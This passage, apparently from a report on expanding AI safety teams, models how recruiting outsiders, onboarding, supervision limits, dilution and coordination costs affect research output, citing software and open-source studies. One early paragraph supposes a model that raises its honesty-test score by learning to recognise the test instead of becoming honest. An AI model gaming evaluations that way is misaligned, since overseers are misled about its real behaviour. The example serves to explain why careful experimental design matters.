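The largest outside pool is capabilities researchers, who work to make AI systems more capable. More than 10,000 people attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2019, and far more engineers build and run AI systems. Both groups are many times larger than the AI safety field.

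Many of these people already do work close to safety research. They can run experiments on large models, keep computing clusters working and change a large codebase without breaking it, all of which technical safety teams need. Some research, such as interpretability and training from human feedback, belongs to both fields because it helps developers build better and safer products. The best of the consultancies that Schons and colleagues tested also show how much engineering skill can carry over.

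The ability to judge whether a result bears on safety may carry over less well than other skills. Suppose a team trains a model to be more honest, and its score on an honesty test rises from 70 to 90 per cent. An engineer used to improving benchmark scores might count this as a success. But the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. Either would explain the score, but they lead to very different behaviour once people use the model. A safety researcher has to think of the second explanation and then design an experiment that distinguishes the two.

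Some capabilities researchers already do this well, because finding out why a score went up is part of good machine learning. There seems to be no study that follows people from capabilities into safety and compares their work with that of researchers who trained in safety. Any estimate of the loss is therefore a guess, but the example team can work out how large a loss it could accept.

The earlier case of 3,600 outsiders assumed that all their skill carried over. The table shows what each of the 20 recruits would produce if they kept only part of their output when they moved, against the 0.72 that the team gets from people it already knows:

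| Share of output kept after the move | Output per recruit, perfect judgement (existing member = 1) | The same, with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| Three quarters | 1.11 | 0.59 |
| Half | 0.74 | 0.40 |

If the team could judge ability perfectly, the outsiders could lose about half their output by moving and still match the insiders. If the team's assessments correlate with real ability at only 0.5, the outsiders could lose no more than 9 per cent. An employer's skill at assessing strangers therefore matters at least as much as the output those strangers lose by moving.

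The pivot penalty gives a very rough idea of which row is realistic. Treating the shift of 0.57 standard deviations as a loss of ability in the example implies that recruits keep about three quarters of their output. This estimate is doubtful, because papers vary for many reasons besides ability, and a move from capabilities to safety is often shorter than the largest pivots that Hill and colleagues studied. The value of 0.7 units a month lies between the two values in that row, so the example can use it for outside recruits too.

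Some people in AI safety have proposed recruiting capabilities researchers in very large numbers, partly because this would also slow the development of more powerful AI. Critics reply that these researchers have well-paid, enjoyable jobs, that several prominent ones have discussed the risks at length without changing their minds, and that safety teams could not absorb many of them at once.

The critics also doubt that the slowdown would be large. Suppose that each doubling of a field's effort adds the same amount of progress. Moving 100 people from a capabilities field of 10,000 to a safety field of 1,000 enlarges safety by 10 per cent and shrinks capabilities by 1 per cent, so the gain to safety is nearly ten times as large as the slowdown. One supporter answers that fewer than 1,000 people drive general progress in AI. If the 100 recruits came from that group and nobody replaced them,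 the two effects would be about equal, but a company that lost some of its best researchers would try hard to replace them.

### Mid-career professionals and the time they need

People with long careers outside machine learning usually have to make a bigger change to enter AI safety. In 2026, 18 experienced professionals who had made serious efforts to join the field described those efforts in interviews, and seven leaders and talent specialists gave the employers' view. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, government, technology and healthcare. Thirteen people called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

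Much of the difficulty was in getting employers to recognise candidates' skills. Nine candidates did not know which signs of competence employers looked for, and three organisations admitted they had trouble judging credentials from outside the field. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another, with about 15 years in digital products, met organisations that could not think of any use for those skills. Seven candidates eventually felt unable to keep trying.

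Employers had reasons for caution, however. One organisation found that past achievement was a poor guide to performance in work trials. Candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

The interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on hiring problems in the field. The interviewers were trying to enter AI safety themselves, and did not separate people who had found jobs from those still looking.

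That earlier article drew on seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from organisations in governance and fieldbuilding. Several participants thought that a competent senior person could learn enough about AI safety within weeks for most generalist jobs, such as operations or management. Professional judgement, by contrast, takes years to acquire. One organisation hired a senior person with no background in AI safety to manage its relations with other institutions. This person learned enough in weeks and made the organisation much more efficient.

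*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* is even more optimistic, and suggests that about a week of reading and a weekend workshop would bring experienced people up to speed reasonably well. It uses Praxis as a model, an event whose organisers picked champion debaters from competition results, invited them to two days of talks and discussion, and then helped those who were interested apply for jobs.

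Someone who had run a small AI safety organisation doubted that newcomers could pick up the field's context in weeks without a great deal of individual mentoring. In their view, a newcomer can summarise the field's disagreements in a few bullet points and think they understand them, without grasping how differently people see the problem. An organisation might then have to keep the newcomer out of senior roles that involve strategy. Participants in the first round of interviews also disagreed about whether a strong project manager without a research background could manage research. One thought they would struggle, while another thought they could pick up the context in weeks.

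Much of this dispute is about which decisions the new hire will make, and that matters most when time is short. A finance director or an events manager can do most of the job by ordinary professional standards, so a few weeks seems a plausible time for them to get up to speed. Someone who decides which research project to stop needs to know what a promising result looks like, and one good hire in institutional relations is little evidence of how long that takes to learn.

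### What outsiders can bring to a young field

When a field's methods are still unsettled, experience with them may be worth less, and a newcomer may bring better ones. For example, deep learning began to replace older statistical methods in machine learning after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet recognised images far better than earlier systems.

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 scientists who had published at the leading conferences NeurIPS or ICML in the decade before the change. It used the text of titles and abstracts to score how similar each scientist's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. After 2013, papers by scientists who scored ten points higher ranked 1.77 percentile points lower in citations on average. The penalty for staying close to old work was near zero until 2015 and then grew. The declining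 popularity of some topics explained only about a fifth of the penalty.

Established scientists and long-standing teams were slower to change direction, which left room for people with less invested in the old methods. Bao and colleagues also cite Azoulay and others, who found that outsiders moved into a field after its star scientists died. Active leading scientists may therefore keep some good newcomers out.

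Even in this favourable case, moving had a drawback. Scientists who scored ten points higher for similarity published about 0.28 more papers a year at these conferences, and their total output was higher even after Bao and colleagues weighted each paper by its citation rank. In a separate comparison of 926 matched pairs, the difference in impact was not statistically significant. Their experience shows that old expertise can lose value quickly, but it is weaker evidence about people who arrive from law or biology, because these scientists were all machine-learning researchers already.

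*The Impact of Boundary Spanning Scholarly Publications and Patents* (Shi, Adamic and colleagues, 2009) found that, among patents and natural-science papers with at least one citation, those that drew on research outside their own area were cited slightly more. In the social sciences, citing one's own field was associated with greater impact. An insider can borrow an outside method by reading about it or working with someone who knows it, so a safety team may be able to get some of this benefit without hiring anyone.

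Across science as a whole, Hill and colleagues found that outsiders were less likely than insiders to produce standout work. This is evidence against the idea that outsiders make up for a lower average by occasionally making large advances that insiders would miss. The doctoral students who changed discipline were no more likely to produce standout work either. In machine learning after 2012, though, the scientists who moved furthest from their earlier work had the best chance of reaching the top 5 or 10 per cent for impact. The case for outsiders therefore depends on whether AI safety is more like machine learning at that time than like an established science.

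Safety organisations could find out what experienced people lose when they move into the field by comparing outsiders and insiders who joined at the same time and looked equally able. They would need to follow both groups for several years and check whether other teams adopted the methods the outsiders brought. MATS could begin with the application records and mentor ratings it already has. Ratings alone would not be enough, because a mentor may give a low score to an approach that nobody in the field has learned to value yet.

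## How long new researchers take to train and who trains them

The example team's new hires produce 0.7 units a month only once they know the job. The team's gain in the first year after an expansion depends on how fast the new hires learn and how much of their colleagues' time they need.

### What a newcomer learns, and from whom

A new technical researcher usually starts by getting access to the computing cluster, finding the code and data, and learning to launch an experiment and notice when it has gone wrong. They might then repeat a finished experiment to see if they get the same result, run experiments that someone else designed, design their own, and eventually choose which questions to study.

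A company's codebase alone can be hard to learn. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed safety researchers at frontier companies for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. The researchers wanted very strong programmers for almost every role, because many developers would get lost in codebases as large as theirs.

Newcomers need different helpers as they progress. Any engineer can explain how to use the computing cluster, and good written instructions can replace most of those conversations. Only someone who knows the project can tell when a surprising result is probably a bug. Judging whether a newcomer's idea deserves three months of work takes research taste, and the people who have it usually have the least time to spare.

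Researchers have studied this process more closely in software companies. Bellamy, Robillard, de Vries and colleagues followed 18 newcomers on 18 projects and described each project as a landscape the newcomer has to find their way around. Herzig and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 developers joining new teams at Microsoft and 15 managers taking on new developers. Most of the onboarding consisted of real engineering tasks, such as fixing bugs or building small features, through which newcomers learned the system and gained confidence.

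A new programmer can be slightly useful within weeks because a large codebase always has small, self-contained jobs. Research has fewer such jobs. Repeating a colleague's experiment is good training, but the team learns little from it unless the original result was wrong.

Teaching newcomers in groups would save experts' time, and MATS has tried it. Seminars were compulsory for its third cohort of fellows, who rated them lower than the next two cohorts did, when attendance was optional. Fellows also rated compulsory reading lower than optional reading. These ratings don't measure how much fellows learned, and people who choose to attend a seminar are more likely to enjoy it. But yams and colleagues concluded that the most valuable work happens between a fellow and a mentor, and a programme cannot offer that to more people without more mentors.

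### The example team's first year

Suppose each of the 20 hires produces nothing on the first day and improves steadily, reaching 0.7 units a month after a year. Each one takes up 0.3 of an experienced researcher's time (a day and a half a week) for the first six months, and 0.1 (half a day a week) after that.

An experienced researcher produces one unit a month, so supervision reduces the team's output by 20 × 0.3 = 6 units a month at first and 2 units a month later on. After t months, the newcomers together produce 14t/12 units a month and have produced 7t²/12 units in total.

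| Months since hiring | Newcomers' monthly output | Monthly output lost to supervision | Team's monthly output | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 17.5 | −12.75 |
| 6 | 7 | 6, then 2 | 21, then 25 | −15 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 2 | 28.5 | +5.25 |
| 12 | 14 | 2 | 32 | +36 |

Monthly output returns to its old level soon after month five, but the team's total output is still 15 units behind at six months and doesn't catch up until a little after month eight. The team ends the year 36 units ahead of the 240 it would have produced without hiring. Doubling headcount therefore raises first-year output by 15 per cent, even though the team is working 60 per cent faster by the end of that year.

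The gain of 36 units is sensitive to the assumptions because it is the difference between two larger numbers, the 84 units newcomers produce and the 48 lost to supervision. If newcomers took two years instead of one to reach 0.7, they would produce only 42 units in the first year, and the team would end that year 6 units behind. McGill University's *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development*, a teaching exercise on Brooks's law, assumes that each newcomer takes a quarter of an experienced person's time. Using that figure for the first six months would raise the gain from 36 to 42 units.

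The calculation also treats all experienced researchers' time as equally valuable. If the supervisors are the strongest researchers on the team and would otherwise produce 2 units a month each, the team loses 96 units of output to supervision over the year and ends it 12 units behind.

A team may not have enough supervisors. Twenty newcomers need the equivalent of six full-time researchers to supervise them for the first six months. Twenty experienced researchers can provide this if each gives up 30 per cent of their time. But if only five of them know enough to guide a newcomer, those five would fall short even if they supervised full-time. The team's supervision capacity, the number of newcomers its experienced researchers can guide before the quality of guidance falls, would then be below 20.

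A team in this position could hire ten people now and ten more in six months. This lowers the peak demand for supervision from six full-time researchers to four, but it also reduces the first year's gain from 36 units to 10.5, because the second group would still be a net loss. Spreading out the hiring is worthwhile only if the team cannot supervise all 20 people at once, and such a team could not expect to gain 36 units.

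### How long programmers take to become fluent

A study of software developers gives some support to the assumption that learning takes a year. *Developer Fluency* (Zhou and Mockus, 2010) used project records to count the tasks developers completed each month after they joined. The number levelled off within a few months on three small and medium-sized projects, but took up to 12 months to level off on a large one.

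When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for task difficulty, however, productivity was still rising at the end of the three years they measured. Developers also kept moving to tasks that mattered more to the whole project. Newcomers apparently learn to do as much work as their colleagues well before they can do equally difficult work.

The choice of measure can hide this difference. According to DX's *Reducing Onboarding Time*, a large study at Microsoft counted developers as fully ramped up when their coding contributions reached the median for existing employees. This measure is easy to calculate, but a developer could reach the median by making simple changes that others had specified.

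Safety employers gave yams and colleagues similarly varied estimates in 2024. They said that experimenters hired from outside the field could need six months or more of training, and that the skills to contribute meaningfully took years to develop in most cases. These estimates are compatible if people can run useful experiments after six months but need years to learn to lead a line of research. The example's rise to 0.7 in one year is therefore reasonable for hires who work under direction, but too optimistic for those who must direct themselves.

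### Why late hiring raises costs more reliably than it causes delay

*Software Project Dynamics* (1991), by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick, describes a computer model of software projects that includes training. They built it from published evidence and interviews with project managers in five organisations. According to *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, which sets out a later version, a new hire in the original model completes half a task a day and an experienced worker completes one. Experienced workers lose output while they train newcomers. Managers in the model also refuse to hire more people than they think their experienced staff can handle.

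In the later version, doubling a team's average experience raises output per person by 25 per cent. New hires bring 0.2 years of relevant experience, compared with a normal level of 1.5 years. By this formula, a team of only new hires would work at about 52 per cent of the normal rate.

It also assumes that a team loses half the experience it gained on one part of a product when it finishes that part and starts the next. If research works the same way, a safety team that switches to a new question has to repeat some onboarding, even if nobody new has joined.

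In simulations with the original model, adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. Hsia, Hsu and Kung reached the same conclusion in 1999, according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*. Gren mentions their study as the only close examination of the law.

Hiring can help the example team finish sooner but at a higher cost. Suppose the team has 240 units of work left, enough to occupy the original 20 researchers for 12 months. With 20 new hires, it finishes in just under 11 months, about five weeks sooner, but pays for 434 researcher-months instead of 240, an increase of 81 per cent. If it has fewer than about 167 units left, the hires raise the cost and also delay the finish. A permanent team recovers some of the extra cost because it keeps the researchers it has trained.

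Other simulations also find that staff experience affects total work more than completion time. *Software-Engineering Process Simulation (SEPS) Model* (Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif, 1992) simulated a project of 128,000 lines of code that about 18 people planned to finish in 95 weeks. Raising the share of experienced staff from 30 to 100 per cent reduced the total work more than the completion time, because managers in the model push a late team to keep to its schedule. Lowering the cap on staff numbers lengthened the project but slightly reduced the total work.

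*A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) found in a simulation that the rates at which people left, joined and learned the job could raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 per cent. *Impact of personnel factors on the recovery of delayed software projects* found in another simulation that a late project can gain significant time if the people who join are skilled and experienced enough.

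A simulation's results follow from its assumptions, so agreement between these models is weaker evidence than it looks, especially since Abdel-Hamid worked on several of them. Lin and colleagues checked their model against a NASA project and matched its schedule with a typical error of about two weeks, but they had first fitted about twenty parameters to that project. Data from one project also cannot show what would have happened with different hiring.

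Data from many real projects are more mixed. QSM, a company that sells software-estimation tools, compared projects with large and small teams. Large teams did not take notably longer than average. They were slightly faster on small projects, but this advantage disappeared at around 100,000 lines of code. On large projects, the clearer effects were higher costs and lower quality. This comparison does not directly test late hiring, because a project may have had a large team from the start.

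Managers still add people to late projects. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, cites a British study of projects that ran more than 30 per cent over schedule or budget, in which about half the managers had tried to recover by adding staff. McConnell argues that Brooks' law applies only near the end of a project, and that people who join earlier raise total output.

### Dilution in a growing team

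The example team has hired once so far. A team that keeps hiring always has newcomers, and the faster it grows, the larger their share. The resulting fall in average experience or competence is called dilution.

Suppose staff numbers grow at a continuous rate g and nobody leaves. T years ago the team was exp(−gT) times its present size. Everyone who was there then is still there, so the share of staff with less than T years' tenure is

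1 − exp(−gT).

If staff numbers double every year, g is 0.69, and half the team has been there for less than a year.

| Growth in staff per year | Share with under one year's tenure | Share with under two years' tenure |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 17% | 32% |
| 50% | 33% | 56% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 200% | 67% | 89% |

The top row uses McAleese's estimate for technical AI safety as a whole. Anthropic's total staff, by contrast, grew from roughly 940 to 5,300 in about 21 months, so at least 82 per cent of its employees had joined in that time. If staff numbers grew at a constant percentage rate, about 63 per cent had been there for less than a year. Anthropic's safety teams may have grown more slowly than the company as a whole.

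Departures increase dilution because replacements are also new. If people leave at a continuous rate a, regardless of tenure, the formula becomes 1 − exp(−(g + a)T). With a at 0.15, a team that doubles every year has 57 per cent of its staff in their first year, compared with 50 per cent without departures. A team that does not grow has 14 per cent of its staff in their first year.

Dilution on this scale is common in software. According to *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, during the release of a single product version, new hires made up 18 to 49 per cent of developers in the product groups studied. The formula gives about the upper figure for a team that doubles over the period.

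The faster a team grows, the more dilution lowers its output. Suppose every researcher takes a year to reach an output of one unit a month and needs the same supervision in that year as the example team's hires. A team that grows by 21 per cent a year then produces about 87 per cent of what it would if everyone were already trained, and one that doubles every year produces about 61 per cent.

Growth is still worthwhile in this calculation, because output doubles each year along with headcount. The shortfall appears when hiring speeds up, stays roughly constant while the team grows at the same rate, and disappears if growth stops. Judged by output per head, a rapid expansion will therefore look worst while hiring is fastest.

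The calculation assumes, however, that newcomers learn equally well in every team. When staff numbers triple each year, there are two people in their first year for every person who has been there longer. Many of those longer-serving people joined only the year before, so beginners learn from people who have only just finished learning themselves. Beginners may also repeat one another's mistakes, and mistakes can spread, as in an example from Lin and colleagues where one design error leads to five coding errors. In safety research, an unnoticed fault in a shared test could mislead everyone who uses it.

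### How fast supervisors can train more supervisors

A team can keep growing without overloading its supervisors only if it produces more of them. Suppose each supervisor brings k people up to supervisor level every τ years, and all of them stay. A group of N supervisors then becomes N(1 + k) after τ years, so the number of supervisors multiplies each year by at most

(1 + k)^(1/τ).

If each supervisor trains two people in two years, the number can grow by at most 73 per cent a year.

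| People each supervisor trains to supervisor level (k) | Training takes 2 years | Training takes 3 years | Training takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 26% | 15% |
| 2 | 73% | 44% | 25% |
| 4 | 124% | 71% | 38% |

Headcount can grow faster than this for a while if each supervisor takes on more juniors. Once supervisors have as many juniors as they can guide well, the supply of supervisors limits growth. An organisation can also train more juniors by hiring supervisors from elsewhere in the field, but their former employers can then train fewer.

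Only people who go on to supervise count towards k, so a mentor who guides five juniors, one of whom later becomes a supervisor, has a k of 1. If a fifth of supervisors and newly trained people leave the field every two years, the limit falls from 73 to 55 per cent.

Shortening the training increases growth more than adding trainees does. Doubling the number of trainees, k, changes the multiplier over the original training period from 1 + k to 1 + 2k. Halving the training time, τ, fits two rounds into the same period and gives (1 + k)², which is larger by k². If k is 2 and τ is 2 years, doubling the number of trainees raises the growth limit from 73 to 124 per cent a year, while halving the training time raises it to 200 per cent. This assumes that people can learn in half the time, which is doubtful for research taste.

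McAleese's growth estimate of 21 per cent a year is well below most of the limits in the table. With k at 2, a limit that low would imply that training a supervisor takes nearly six years. Either training is very slow, or few juniors become supervisors, or something besides supervision has also slowed the field's growth. Many organisations were short of money for much of the period that McAleese covers, so the historical rate is weak evidence of which limit applies now that funding is growing faster.

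### What AI safety employers say about supervision

Teichman found in the late-2025 interviews for MATS Research that employers describe supervision as the main limit today. Many therefore hire only people who can work almost alone from the start, and they rely on trusted references because a poor hire would use up supervision they cannot spare.

This policy makes sense for each employer but harms the field. An employer that trains a junior pays for the supervision, but another organisation may get the benefit by hiring that person two years later. If every employer waits for someone else to do the training, k approaches zero and the number of supervisors stops growing. Grants that pay for supervisors' time could partly correct this, provided experienced researchers are willing to supervise.

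Fellowships let employers watch people work before hiring them. But some employers told MATS Research that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

A good mentor can make it hard to tell whether a fellow can do research independently, because the mentor often supplies the question, catches mistakes early and stops the fellow from spending weeks on something hopeless. Suppose 80 per cent of independent researchers and 70 per cent of the others produce good work under these conditions. An employer who thinks a fellow has a 50 per cent chance of being independent should raise that to only 53 per cent after seeing good work. If fellows worked alone and the success rates were 60 and 20 per cent, good work would raise it to 75 per cent. Three months is also about the length of a single project, so fellows have few chances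 to show that they know when to drop one.

Some employers proposed watching candidates for longer in realistic conditions. Others proposed four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research. A four-week trial may show whether someone writes good code and fits in with the team, but it seems even less likely than a three-month fellowship to show whether they can work alone.

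Employers also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation for each fellow, covering independence and research taste. This would take little effort and could let employers who do not know the mentor use what the mentor has learned about the fellow.

A fellowship also shortens onboarding if the same team then hires the fellow. Suppose all 20 of the example team's recruits had already spent three months with it, learning at the usual rate. Each would start at 0.175 units a month, need close supervision for only three more months and reach 0.7 units a month after nine. The team's first-year gain would be 85 units instead of 36. Part of that difference arises because some of the losses from training would fall before the first year. The team would have lost about 13 units during the fellowship, or about 26 if it had tried out 40 fellows to find 20 it wanted.

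The interviews call for some caution. MATS Research describes its account as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and it spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. It chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. It also runs a training programme, so it benefits if people believe training is scarce. There is no count of how many juniors each organisation supervises or how much time this takes, so the figures for both in the example team are invented.

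In the winter and spring of 2024, yams and colleagues conducted 31 interviews to test the common claim that a lack of research leaders held the field back, and found it only partly true. It applied mainly to mid-sized organisations, and even there people skills often mattered more than research insight. Small organisations usually had plenty of ideas from their founders. Employers mostly wanted managers and more people to run experiments. One interviewer estimated that each new manager would allow an organisation to hire five to ten more people to run experiments.

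People in the later interviews put much more weight on seniority and independence. The field had grown quickly in between, leaving each senior researcher with many more juniors to guide, so the shortage itself may have shifted toward senior researchers. But the two rounds included different people, and MATS did not formally check how well its 2024 findings had held up. Teams that now struggle to supervise their juniors could again use many of them if they found enough supervisors.

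### When training outlasts the money

Funders can start an expansion in training that continues after their spending stops growing. Between 1998 and 2003, the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health from just under $14 billion to about $27 billion. Universities built laboratories, hired scientists and took on more doctoral students. After 2003 the budget stopped keeping up with inflation.

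Training a biomedical scientist takes much longer than those five years. A student who began a doctorate in 2001 might finish around 2007 and then spend several years as a postdoctoral researcher before competing for a first major grant. Many people who entered the field because of the increase were therefore ready for independent work only after it had ended.

Applications kept rising after NIH funding stopped growing, and the share of research project grant applications that NIH funded fell from about 30 per cent in 2003 to about 20 per cent in 2006. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, argue that the rapid increase in funding and its abrupt slowdown created serious problems, particularly for younger researchers.

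The growth formula shows why a slowdown is hard on trainees. Suppose 100 supervisors each train two people over two years. While the field is growing at its limit, all 200 trainees can become supervisors. If the budget levels off and 10 supervisors leave in those two years, there are only 10 supervisor openings for the 200. Some of the other 190 can do useful work under a supervisor, but only if there is money to employ them.

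AI safety has a similar risk on a shorter timescale. Fellowships last months, so the number of trainees can change with funding much faster than the number of doctoral students did. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding is on course to roughly triple in one year. But it still takes years to become a supervisor, and someone who enters the field in 2026 because of that money may be ready to lead a team in 2029 or 2030. Funders could reduce the risk by committing some of the money several years in advance, so that posts still exist when their trainees are ready to fill them.

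## How management and coordination costs grow with team size

Even after newcomers finish training, everyone on a larger team keeps spending more time on coordination because they have more colleagues to keep up with. This would slow the example team even if all 20 newcomers arrived fully trained.

### Pairs, sub-teams and managers

In a team of n people, each person has n − 1 colleagues. Multiplying these two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

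n(n − 1)/2.

Twenty researchers form 190 pairs and 40 form 780, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Suppose that keeping up with each colleague takes 0.5 per cent of a researcher's time, or 12 minutes in a 40-hour week. In a team of 20, each person has 19 colleagues and spends 9.5 per cent of their time on coordination. In a team of 40, each person spends 19.5 per cent. The time left for research falls from 90.5 to 80.5 per cent, which multiplies everyone's output by 0.805/0.905, or about 0.89. Once its newcomers are trained, the example team therefore produces 30.2 units a month instead of 34, and its speed-up is 1.5 instead of 1.7.

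Each further hire adds less research time than the one before. If every researcher spends 0.5 per cent of their time keeping up with each colleague, a 41st researcher would have 80 per cent of their time left for research, but would also take 0.5 per cent from each of the 40 others, or 20 per cent of one person's time. The net gain would be 60 per cent of one researcher's time, assuming the new hire is as competent as the others. Total research time would peak at about 100 people, with each spending about half their time keeping up with colleagues.

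Many organisations are far larger than that. They usually avoid the need for everybody to talk to everybody by dividing people into sub-teams and having managers carry information between them. Suppose the example team forms four sub-teams of ten, and only the four leads talk across teams. Most researchers then keep up with nine colleagues, which takes 4.5 per cent of their time. Each lead also keeps up with the three other leads, which brings their share to 6 per cent. Only 186 pairs need to stay in touch, slightly fewer than when the team was a single group of 20.

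Six per cent is too little in practice, because managers also have to plan work, review results and solve problems. The table therefore includes cases in which the leads, all chosen from the original 20 researchers, spend half their time on management.

| How the 40 researchers are organised | Pairs in regular contact | Average time spent on coordination and management | Team's monthly output |
|---|---|---|---|
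| One group | 780 | 19.5% | 30.2 units |
| Four sub-teams, leads spend 6% of their time | 186 | 4.7% | 35.8 units |
| Four sub-teams, leads spend half their time | 186 | 9.1% | 33.9 units |
| The same, if each lead used to produce 2 units a month | 186 | 9.1% | 31.9 units |

Dividing the team helps in every case, but if the leads were its most productive researchers, their management work cancels about 70 per cent of the gain. Some of the improvement would also have been possible without hiring, because the original 20 could have raised their output to 21.1 units a month by forming two sub-teams of ten.

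The table doesn't account for information being lost or delayed as it passes through managers. Suppose a researcher in one sub-team finds a fault in a test that another sub-team also uses. The researcher tells their lead, who tells the other lead, who tells the people running the test. If each retelling preserves 90 per cent of the relevant detail, 73 per cent remains after all three. If the leads meet once a week, the message is also delayed by half a week on average, while the second team keeps collecting bad data. Decisions that need several leads to agree are slower for the same reason.

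Teams can reduce these losses by letting researchers contact each other directly and by writing things down. Both take time, so the best arrangement depends on how often one sub-team's results affect another's work.

### What open-source projects show about team size

The 0.5 per cent in the example is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for AI safety teams. The largest body of evidence on team size comes from open-source software, because these projects publish a dated record of each set of changes, called a commit, and who made it.

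Ingo Scholtes and colleagues (2016) studied 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers. They measured output by the number of characters changed, and counted as a team member anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that output per team member in these projects was proportional to team size to the power −0.86. At that rate, doubling a team lowers output per member by 45 per cent and raises total output by only 10 per cent.

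The decline was much smaller among developers active in a given week. The exponent for output per active developer was −0.36, which means each produces 22 per cent less when the team doubles. Much of the larger figure therefore probably reflects people who made one small contribution and then counted as team members for months.

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, built a more balanced sample. They began with records of more than 125 million online code repositories, most of which were personal, inactive, copied or unrelated to software. They chose 201 active projects from the rest, spread across team sizes from 2 to 1,711. They then divided each project's history into 42-week periods and measured output in eight ways, from the number of commits to the complexity of the code.

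Output per person fell with team size on all eight measures. When Gote and colleagues held constant how many colleagues' code each developer edited and what share of the editing was on other people's code, doubling a team went with 22 to 30 per cent less output per person. Teams cannot usually double while both stay the same, so the comparison without these controls may be closer to what a manager would see. Its coefficients imply a fall of 13 to 21 per cent. The example team's fall of 11 per cent is slightly smaller.

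Team size alone explained at most 11 per cent of the variation in output per person. Including the two collaboration measures in the analysis raised this to about half. Output per person could be thousands of times higher in one small team than in another. The results therefore support a general tendency, but a manager could not use them to predict what a particular team would gain from ten more people. For two of the eight measures, output per person seemed to peak at 7 or 19 members, but Gote and colleagues warn against treating either as the best team size.

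Coordination is a plausible cause of the decline. In *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), which traced who edited whose code, developers got less done when editing a colleague's code than when editing their own. Someone changing unfamiliar code has to work out what it does and whether the change will break something. A larger team may create more of this work. Researchers who share a codebase for experiments have the same difficulty.

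Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, checked the result by repeating the analysis on ten of the 201 projects with four different programs for extracting the records. Part of the original data-processing code was missing, so they reconstructed it with help from one of its authors. Output per person fell with team size in every version, but the size of the fall varied. When output is measured in functions (self-contained blocks of code), the original data for these ten projects imply that doubling a team reduces output per person by 30 per cent, while the four new extractions imply 46 to 48 per cent. The link between output and the number of colleagues whose code a developer edited could be positive or negative depending on the program. The evidence that larger teams produce less per person is therefore stronger than the evidence about why.

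### How another group found the opposite

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) had reached a very different conclusion from similar data in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*. They looked at 164 open-source projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors, and compared the number of people active in each five-day period with the number of commits in that period. On average, output grew with the number of active people raised to the power 4/3, so twice as many people produced about 2.5 times as much.

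Sornette and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that work prompts more work, for example when one developer's new feature gives others something to fix or build on. The other is that a few people contribute most of the work, so a larger group is more likely to include one of them, which raises the group's average output.

The second explanation gives an employer little reason to expect the same gains from hiring. It depends on people joining more or less at random, so that the next person is as likely to be exceptional as the last. An employer that hires the strongest candidates first has already taken the exceptional people it could identify. The first explanation could apply to a research team, particularly a small one whose members give each other ideas. But Maillart and Sornette acknowledge that once more than 30 to 50 people were active in the same five days, output grew only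 in proportion to their number, or more slowly.

Both groups thought the choice of projects might explain their disagreement, because Scholtes and colleagues had chosen only projects with more than 50 contributors, while most of Sornette's 164 were smaller. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. With Scholtes's method, output grew more slowly than team size in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's set. With Sornette's method, it grew faster than team size in 55 of 58 projects from Scholtes's set. The choice of method evidently mattered more than the choice of projects.

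Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette's group had divided each project into 250-day stretches and estimated how output grew with team size in each one. Gut and Goldman could reproduce the published results only by discarding every stretch in which the relationship was not statistically clear. This removes many of the weakest relationships, which raises the average exponent. Without the filter, the average fell by about 15 per cent. A fall of that size would reduce an exponent of 4/3 to about 1.14, so that doubling the team would multiply output by 2.2.

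The start of a project can distort the results of Scholtes's method. A few developers may write code privately for a year and then upload it all in their first week on a public site. That week's output then looks enormous for such a small team, and every later, larger team looks slow by comparison. When Gut and Goldman left out the first 330 days, the number of Sornette's projects in which output grew faster than team size rose from 29 of 159 to 65 of 150.

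Correcting both problems removed only about half of the disagreement. Across both sets, Sornette's corrected method still showed faster-than-proportional growth in about 85 per cent of projects, compared with 37 per cent for Scholtes's method.

The way each group counted people may explain some of the rest. In a project with ten regular developers, two might make one commit each in a quiet week, and eight might make three each in the week before a release. Four times as many active people have then produced 12 times as much, although the team has not grown. Counting over five days can therefore make a busy week look like the benefit of a larger team. Over 295 days, the count can include many occasional contributors, which makes larger teams look less productive per person. If ten regulars produce ten units each and ten occasional contributors produce one each, average output is 5.5, but no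 regular has slowed down.

Even a perfect count would not show that larger teams cause lower output per person, because nobody assigned these projects a team size at random. A successful project attracts more contributors, and it also has more users who would be affected if something broke, so each change may need more care. Output per person would then fall as the team grew, even if coordination took no time. Many contributors are also volunteers who choose their own tasks and hours, whereas a safety team can assign work and pay managers to coordinate it.

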